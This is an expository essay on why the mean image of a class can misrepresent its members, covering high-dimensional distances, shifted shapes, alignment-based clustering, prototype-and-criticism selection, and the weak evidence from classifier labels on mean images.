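Batterman and Woodward use the results of Refinetti and colleagues to argue that networks succeed because they find higher-order correlations in images, although they call the evidence from the copies "somewhat preliminary". They think means and covariances are not enough to determine an image's class. To support this, they compare digits by how often two pixels a fixed distance apart are both white, and then by how often three are. 4s and 7s are noticeably easier to tell apart in the plots for three pixels.

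This comparison understates what pairs of pixels can reveal, because it averages over all positions in the image. A 6 has the same averaged two-pixel statistics when turned upside down, though it then looks like a 9. A covariance matrix preserves the position of each pair, and the class means preserve the position of each pixel. The low accuracy of models trained only on the means and covariances of CIFAR-10 is better evidence for the same conclusion.

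Batterman and Woodward are more useful on why learning simple statistics first should help at all. They argue that no ordering of hypotheses from simple to complex is right for every kind of data. A preference for smooth functions suits photographs because neighbouring pixels usually have similar brightness. Tabular data often lacks this structure, and networks tend to do worse on it than methods based on decision trees. The class means may therefore describe networks early in training well on CIFAR-10 partly because of the structure of photographs, and not only because of how networks learn.

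Biderman and colleagues call research on the distributional simplicity bias a promising foundation for a theory of training, but suggest that the real bias may be towards patterns that occur disproportionately often in the training data. Patterns that low-order statistics describe well may simply be common in nature, or common because of how people collect data. In that case, a network early in training would follow the class means only where the difference between them comes from a common pattern.

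Newer experiments on image classifiers do not settle whether trained networks use the class means. *A Fourier perspective on the learning dynamics of neural networks* (2026) treats each image as a sum of waves and finds that simple networks learn to use the strength of the waves (amplitude) before their positions (phase). It links amplitude to lower-order statistics and phase to higher-order ones. This supports the idea that networks learn lower-order statistics first, but it is little evidence about mean images, because shifting every wave in every photograph by a random amount would leave the amplitudes unchanged but turn the class means into flat grey. *A theory of learning data statistics in diffusion models* (2026) reports the same bias in networks that generate images, which have no classes to tell apart.

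*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, notes that controlled changes to the training data would give the strongest evidence of how data statistics affect a model, but that researchers rarely make them at realistic scales because of the cost. A small version would take little compute. Suppose that one pixel is very bright in 5% of the images of class B and always dark in class A. Two other pixels match in 95% of the images of class A and differ in 95% of those of class B, but each has the same mean in both classes. The class means then differ only at the first pixel, and the matching rule appears only in how the other two pixels vary together. If networks learn means first, they should pick up the bright pixel before the matching rule. If they learn common patterns first, they should pick up the matching rule before the bright pixel, and the difference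 between the class means would poorly describe what the network uses, even early in training.

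## Why the mean of many images can misrepresent them

A mean image can fail to show what the images in a class look like, whether or not a network uses the class means. It may lie far from all of them, wash out a shape they share, or blend two kinds of object into a third kind that doesn't exist. These failures have different causes, and a remedy for one often doesn't fix another.

### Every image is far from the mean

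Suppose the 3,072 pixel values in a class of 32 by 32 colour images are independent, each with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.25 (ignoring the limits on pixel values). The squared distance from an image to the class mean is the sum of 3,072 squared deviations, which average 0.0625 each, so the sum is about 192 and the distance about 13.9. The difference between two images has twice the variance in every pixel value, so two images are about √384, or 19.6, apart.

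These distances hardly vary, because large and small deviations balance out over thousands of pixels. If the pixel values are Gaussian, the distance to the mean has a standard deviation of only 0.18. Among 5,000 images, the size of a CIFAR-10 training class, the closest would be about 13.2 from the mean. The images form a thin shell around the mean, as in the latent space of FlowGMM, with none close to the mean itself.

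The mean is nevertheless closer to the images than they are to one another. For any point a,

average of ‖x − a‖² = V + ‖a − m‖²

where m is the class mean and V is the average squared distance from the images to m. Any step away from m adds to the total, so no single point is closer to the class by this measure. In this example m is a flat grey picture. It is the best summary in terms of squared distance, and it looks like none of the images.

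Real pixels are correlated, but this doesn't change the averages. V is the sum of the pixel variances, whatever the correlations, and the average squared distance between two independently chosen images is always 2V. Correlation changes how much individual distances vary around those averages. For Gaussian images, the squared distance to the mean typically varies by a fraction √(2/D) of its average, where

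D = (Σλ_i)² / Σλ_i²

and the λ_i are the variances along the principal directions of the covariance matrix. D acts as an effective number of dimensions. It is 3,072 for independent pixels, which gives a variation of 2.6%. If every pair of pixels has a correlation of 0.3, D falls to about 11 and the variation rises to 43%.

Most of that extra variation is overall brightness. An image whose brightness is two standard deviations from average lies 19.1 from the mean, and one with exactly average brightness lies 11.6 from it. Even the second image is far from the mean, because the other 3,071 directions also contribute to the distance.

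The factor of two roughly holds for Fashion-MNIST. When Skeptric picked three sandal images at random, the average squared difference per pixel between a sandal image and the nearest of the three was 0.076. Replacing each of the three with the average of the sandal images closest to it reduced this to 0.041.

Real images also have close neighbours, which independent pixels would never produce. For one shirt in the same notebook, the three nearest training images were all shirts, with squared differences of 0.013 to 0.016 per pixel. The notebook also prints distances for six other training images, and these ranged from 0.118 to 0.248. The mean is therefore closer to a given image than a typical other image is, but a few images can be much closer than the mean. This helps explain why the nearest-neighbour classifier is so much more accurate than the nearest-centroid rule on this dataset.

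Averaging can also produce a class mean that lies nearest to images from other classes. The nearest-centroid score subtracts ½‖m_k‖², which is small for a faint mean image, so garments that closely resemble none of the ten means tend to be assigned to a class with a faint one. Skeptric found that the rule predicted "sandal" more often than any other class, and did so for several kinds of garment. The mean sandal was also the most blurred of the ten.

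### What the medoid fixes

The medoid is an actual member of the class, so it has normal contrast and sharp edges. But by the formula above, the example with the smallest total squared distance to the others is the one closest to the mean. The usual definition of the medoid adds up unsquared distances, which gives a similar ranking in most cases. A medoid is therefore roughly the real image that most resembles the average, and it shares some of the average's faults.

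In the class with independent pixels, the medoid of 5,000 images would be about 19.1 from the others, compared with 19.6 for an ordinary image. Calling it "the most typical" example would be accurate, but it is hardly more central than the rest, and a fresh sample of 5,000 would produce a completely different picture.

Some networks use a version of this remedy in latent space. Carmichael and colleagues describe prototype projection, in which a network replaces each learned prototype with the latent position of the most similar training image and displays that image. They object that very different images can share a latent position, so the displayed image may differ from the prototype in ways that matter to the viewer but don't change the latent position. They also describe an alternative by Ma and colleagues, which treats a prototype as a ball in latent space and displays every training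 image inside it. This takes up more room, but it lets the viewer see what varies among the images.

### One shape in many places

Suppose every image in a class is 28 by 28 pixels and shows a white vertical bar, three pixels wide, on a black background. The bar is equally likely to start at any of the 28 columns, and it wraps around at the edge. Each pixel is white in 3 of the 28 possible images, so the class mean is a uniform grey of 3/28, or 0.107, with no bar in it, even though every image has one.

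Smaller shifts produce blur. If the bar moves by at most one column to either side, with equal probability, the mean has brightness 1/3, 2/3, 1, 2/3 and 1/3 across five columns. In general, shifting spreads each point of the shape over all the positions it can take. The width of the blur shows how far the shape moves only if one already knows that the shape itself is constant.

The medoid doesn't help here, because all 28 images have the same total distance to the others and the choice between them is arbitrary. Adding one completely black image to the class gives a worse result. The black image becomes the medoid, because it lies 9.2 from every bar, while each bar lies about 12.3 from the other images on average.

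Since blur reflects variety, an average image can be used to test a dataset's diversity. Deng, Dong and colleagues (2009) did this in *ImageNet*, when their collection had 3.2 million photographs in 5,247 categories. They had tried to gather objects in varied positions, viewpoints and poses, with varied backgrounds. To measure whether they had succeeded, they averaged the photographs in a category, shrank the result to 32 by 32 pixels, and saved it with lossless compression. A diverse category averages to a nearly flat grey image, which compresses well, so a small file indicates diversity.

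The comparison covered elephants, okapis, pandas and platypuses, with equal numbers of photographs from ImageNet and from Caltech101, a smaller and older collection. Caltech101's averages were sharper and more structured, evidently because its photographs of each animal have similar compositions, with the animal in much the same pose and part of the frame. Deng and colleagues also report that ImageNet is about as diverse as Caltech256, whose makers set out to make it more varied than Caltech101.

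A recognizable average okapi from Caltech101 is therefore evidence about how people collected the photographs. The average okapi from ImageNet is greyer, although okapis are no less distinctive there. File size is also a flawed measure of variety, because it doesn't separate differences in position from differences in content. The average of the 28 bar images would produce the smallest possible file, even though they all show the same object.

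Averaging images can preserve colour even when it loses shape, because a shifted patch of green is still green. In *White Noise Analysis of Neural Networks*, Borji and Lin note that the class is easier to guess from the mean image for some CIFAR-10 classes, such as frogs, than for others.

### Aligning while averaging

The obvious cure for misalignment is to line up the images before averaging them. This requires something to line them up with, and the natural candidate is the average, which one doesn't have yet. Frey and Jojic, in *Transformation-Invariant Clustering Using the EM Algorithm* (2003), get around this by estimating both together:

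1. Start with a random picture as the current guess for the mean.
2. For each image and each possible shift, measure how well the shifted guess matches the image, and convert the matches into probabilities that add up to 1.
3. Undo each shift, and average the results over all images and shifts, weighting them by those probabilities. This gives the new guess.
4. Return to step 2 until the guess stops changing.

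With several clusters, step 2 covers every combination of a cluster c and a transformation T. The probability of a combination, given the image x, is proportional to

π_{T,c} · N(x; T m_c, T Φ_c Tᵀ + Ψ)

Here N is the Gaussian density, m_c is the current mean of the cluster, and π_{T,c} is how common the combination is. The model has two kinds of noise. Φ_c moves with the object, as blinking eyes do, and Ψ stays fixed relative to the camera, like a reflection on a window.

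In a simple example of the procedure, each image is a row of four pixels with one white pixel, equally often in each position, so the ordinary mean is (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25). The first guess is (0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1), and the noise moves with the object and has a fixed variance of 0.1. For every image, the most probable shift is the one that matches its white pixel with the 0.4. The guess becomes (0.64, 0.24, 0.09, 0.03) after one round, (0.98, 0.02, 0.00, 0.00) after two, and almost exactly (1, 0, 0, 0) after three. The starting picture is random because a uniform first guess would make all the shifts equally probable and so would never change.

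Using probabilities for the shifts, instead of picking the best one, matters most at the beginning, when the guess is so poor that the best match is probably wrong.

Frey and Jojic tested this on 230 noisy images of one sample from a scanning electron microscope, whose electronics had shifted each image at random. They allowed all 7,840 shifts of the 140 by 56 pixel frame. The aligned mean showed details that the straight average had lost, and four runs from different random starts gave nearly the same picture. Overfitting is unlikely to explain the added detail, because the aligned model has only one more parameter than the straight average. Matching each image to the first one before averaging gave a clearer result than the straight average but a less sharp one than the aligned mean, presumably because the first image is as noisy as the rest.

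A second experiment used 200 frames from a video that cuts between two people walking past a cluttered background. With four clusters, the aligned means showed two clear versions of each person, while the four ordinary cluster means were much blurrier.

The method needs a list of possible transformations, which grows quickly when they are combined: 7,840 shifts and 100 rotations give 784,000 cases to check for every image and cluster. Frey and Jojic (2001) write in *Fast, Large-Scale Transformation-Invariant Clustering* that the main criticism of their earlier work is this exhaustive search. For shifts alone, a shortcut based on the Fourier transform removes most of the computation.

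### Learning how to align

Monnier, Groueix and Aubry (2020), in *Deep Transformation-Invariant Clustering*, replace the search with a network that looks at an image and predicts the transformation. They adapt k-means, so the quantity to minimise is

Σ_i min_k ‖x_i − T_{f_k(x_i)}(c_k)‖²

For each image x_i, the predictor f_k predicts how to transform the prototype image c_k, and x_i belongs to the cluster whose transformed prototype is closest to it. Training adjusts the prototypes and the predictors together. For MNIST, the allowed transformations are affine (shifting, rotating, scaling and slanting), thickening or thinning the strokes, and gentle local bending. Training begins without transformations and adds them one kind at a time.

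The method transforms the prototypes instead of the images to avoid a trivial solution. When Monnier and colleagues transformed the images on MNIST, the predictors learned to turn every digit into a black image, and the prototypes also became black, so the two matched perfectly.

Both methods in the table compare pixels and use no labels. Accuracy again uses the best one-to-one matching of clusters to classes, and the figures are averages over ten runs.

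| Dataset | Ordinary k-means | K-means with learned alignment |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 54.8% | 97.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 54.1% | 61.2% |
| FRGC (faces of 20 people) | 22.7% | 39.6% |
| SVHN | 12.2% | 36.4% |

With a distance measure unaffected by slant, size and thickness, the MNIST digits very nearly form the ten groups that k-means could not find in the raw pixels. The prototypes are also much sharper than ordinary cluster means.

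Results improve far less on Fashion-MNIST. Its garments are already fairly well aligned, and better alignment does little to separate coats from pullovers. The run that fitted the images best reached only 57.4%, below the average of the ten runs, so a better fit did not mean better agreement with the retailer's categories.

If the permitted transformations can be undone and combined freely, as affine ones can, a slanted or enlarged copy of an aligned prototype can fit the images as well as the original. The slant, size and position of the displayed 7 therefore carry no information about the 7s in the dataset. Monnier and colleagues suggest a small penalty on the transformations to select one version for display.

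Too much freedom in transforming the prototypes can also make them misleading. An early version of the method could mix a prototype's red, green and blue values in any proportion, and training produced a second, different picture in the green channel. If digits could be rotated by half a turn, 6s and 9s could end up in the same cluster. The prototypes therefore depend as much on someone's choice of which differences to ignore as on the images.

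The method's results on photographs depend on the scene. From 1,892 pictures of Florence cathedral, it produced some very sharp prototypes, typically of nearly flat scenes, which distort in simple ways when the viewpoint changes. Prototypes of scenes with strong depth were blurrier. With 15,000 unfiltered Instagram images per hashtag, some prototypes showed recognisable poses, but many images belonged to prototypes that are hard to interpret.

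### Red cars, blue cars and purple cars

Suppose a class contains equal numbers of red and blue cars, perfectly aligned. A red pixel has the values (1, 0, 0) and a blue one (0, 0, 1), so the mean is (0.5, 0, 0.5), a purple car. This mean is more misleading than a blurred one because it is sharp, and viewers can't tell from it that the class contains no purple cars. In the extreme case, the XOR arrangement, two different classes that each consist of two such groups have the same mean.

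One remedy is to compute several centres for each class. With two centres, k-means would separate the red cars from the blue ones. The number of centres is hard to choose when nobody knows how many kinds of image a class contains. Monnier and colleagues could find the right number for the MNIST test digits from a bend in the curve of error against number of clusters. The curve for photographs of Notre-Dame had no clear bend, and there may be no correct number for them.

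The number of clusters and the random start may matter less than one would expect. Frey and Jojic clustered 400 video frames of one person in different poses, using one to eight clusters and four random starts for each number. The starts gave similar pictures, and adding a cluster tended to split a blurry centre into two clearer ones. Some solutions included an odd centre with a bright rectangular blob, but its share of the frames was always well below that of the others. Printing each centre's share next to its picture would help readers spot such centres.

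When a network learns several centres itself, high dimensions make it hard to keep them distinct. ProtoFlow's training objective rewards distance between the Gaussians of a class, using the squared Hellinger distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. For two Gaussians with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, it is 1 − exp(−‖μ₁ − μ₂‖²/8). If the centres differ by only 0.2 in each of 3,072 latent coordinates, ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² is 123 and the result is 0.9999998. This is so close to the maximum that moving the centres further apart barely increases the reward. Carmichael and colleagues divide the exponent by the number of dimensions, which lowers the value to 0.005, so training can still increase it by separating the centres.

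### Prototypes and criticisms

A second remedy is to show real examples, including some that the typical ones fail to represent. Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016), in *Examples Are Not Enough, Learn to Criticize! Criticism for Interpretability*, call the typical examples prototypes and the others criticisms. In slides of the same title about the paper, Jitkrittum (2017) points out that methods such as k-medoids, which picks several medoids at once, supply only prototypes.

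Their method, MMD-critic, chooses prototypes whose distribution is as close as possible to that of the whole dataset. *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (2022) gives the quantity that it minimises, for m prototypes z and n examples x:

MMD² = (1/m²) Σ k(z_i, z_j) − (2/mn) Σ k(z_i, x_j) + (1/n²) Σ k(x_i, x_j)

The kernel k measures similarity and is 1 for identical images. The first term penalises prototypes that resemble one another, the second rewards prototypes that resemble the data, and the third doesn't depend on which prototypes are chosen. The method starts with no prototypes and repeatedly adds the example that lowers MMD² the most.

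Suppose a class contains eight red cars and two blue ones, placed at 0 and 3 on a colour scale, with k(a, b) = exp(−(a − b)²). The similarity of a red car to a blue one is then almost zero. With a single prototype, MMD² is 1 − 1.6 + 0.68 = 0.08 for a red car, 1.28 for a blue car, and 0.56 for the mean colour, which lies at 0.6 on the scale. Lower values indicate a closer match to the class, so by this measure a red car represents it far better than the purplish average.

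The second prototype is another red car, because one red and one blue would overstate the share of blue cars and raise MMD² to 0.18. The first blue car is the third prototype. ProtoDash, a variant described in *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021), avoids this delay by weighting each prototype. One red car and one blue car, weighted 0.8 and 0.2, match the data perfectly.

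Criticisms come from parts of the dataset that the prototypes underrepresent. One can score an example by its average similarity to the data minus its average similarity to the prototypes. After the first red prototype is chosen, a red car scores 0.8 − 1 = −0.2 and a blue car scores 0.2, so the blue car is the natural criticism. Another rule keeps the criticisms different from one another.

In a pilot study, Kim and colleagues concluded that prototypes and criticisms helped participants understand and reason about the data. *SAMOSA* (2025), a paper on choosing which images to label, reports that participants classified most accurately when they saw both kinds of example. This is direct evidence that the extra examples help, and most pictures of centroids have no such evidence to support them. But the study was only a pilot, and it was not designed to compare criticisms with mean images.

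MMD-critic also depends on the kernel. In the class of 3,072 independent pixels, the squared distance between two images is always close to 384. With k = exp(−‖a − b‖²/384), nearly every pair has a similarity between 0.35 and 0.39, so MMD² is almost the same for a good prototype as for a bad one. Shifted bars are still a problem, because bars that do not overlap are all equally dissimilar. *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* notes that MMD-critic analyses only the dataset, so its prototypes, like the class means, would be the same for every classifier.

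### What the classifier's label for a mean is worth

A mean image may not match what the network has learned, even if the network labels the average 3 as a 3 with 99% confidence.

If a linear classifier labels the mean of many images correctly, that is little evidence that it labels the individual images correctly. The score of the mean image is the average of the images' scores, so a few extreme scores can outweigh the rest. Suppose a two-class classifier scores the correct class 29 points above the other class on one image and 1 point below it on nine others. On average, the correct class is 2 points ahead, so the classifier labels the mean image correctly with 88% confidence, even though it gets nine of the ten images wrong.

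In a deep network, the mean may fall on a different linear piece from every image in the class, in which case even that relationship no longer holds. Training did not require the network to give any particular output for a low-contrast blend of thousands of photographs. Fawzi and colleagues found that mixtures of only five images from one decision region usually fell outside it. If the network labels a class mean correctly, the mean could really resemble the class, or the label could be an accident of how the network extends its decisions to unfamiliar inputs.

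Such accidents can come with very high confidence. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2015), Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune used evolutionary search to produce images that people see as static or abstract patterns. Networks for MNIST and ImageNet assigned many of them to familiar classes with over 99% confidence. These images came from a deliberate search, whereas nobody optimises a mean image to fool a network, so the result shows only that high confidence does not imply a recognisable object.

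Classifiers can also give unfamiliar inputs odd labels when no one has searched for inputs that produce them. GoogLeNet assigned all of Borji and Lin's structured noise images to one class, and FlowGMM classified most handwritten digits as sandals.

One can make the test more informative by moving gradually from a real image to the mean, with

x_t = (1 − t)x + t m

and recording the label and confidence as t rises from 0 to 1. If most images of the class keep their label all the way, the mean at least belongs to the same region by a route that starts from real data. A useful control is to average equally many images from random classes, since a network that returns a confident label for that picture will probably return one for any smooth grey image. Neither test turns the mean into an input that the classifier will meet in use. For that purpose, accuracy on real images is the better measure.

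### Why MNIST escapes most of this

Many demonstrations of centroid pictures use MNIST, which avoids most of these problems. Its makers centred the digits and scaled them to a standard size, so the remaining shifts of a stroke are small compared with the digit. The stroke therefore blurs in the mean, like the bar that moves by one column, instead of dissolving into grey. The background is black in every image, so it stays black in the mean and the digit stands out. The images are also greyscale, so there are no red and blue versions to blend.

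The nearest-centroid rule depends on how the images were prepared. If each digit had a random colour on a background of another random colour, both drawn from the same distribution, every pixel would have the same average colour whether or not it belonged to the digit. All ten class means would then be the same flat grey. The digits would be as legible as before, but the nearest-centroid rule would do no better than chance.

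Monnier and colleagues created a dataset of this kind and also used affNIST, in which MNIST digits have random shifts, rotations and other affine distortions. They compared their method with IMSAT and IIC, which also group images without labels, using learned features.

| Method | MNIST | affNIST | MNIST with random colours |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMSAT | 98.4% | 18.2% | 10.6% |
| IIC | 98.4% | 57.6% | 10.6% |
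| K-means with learned alignment | 97.3% | 95.5% | 96.7% |

The columns are only roughly comparable, because IMSAT and IIC had extra help on standard MNIST, such as altered copies of the training images. But two methods that look almost perfect on the prepared digits fall to or near chance when the colours vary. The aligned version of k-means holds up because it can change the position and colour of its prototypes.

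Centring and scaling leave slant and rotation in place. Allowing only affine changes raised the accuracy of k-means on ordinary MNIST from 54.8% to 90.1%, most of the total improvement. Even on MNIST, the dataset that suits averaging best, much of the difference between one 4 and another is the angle at which it was written.
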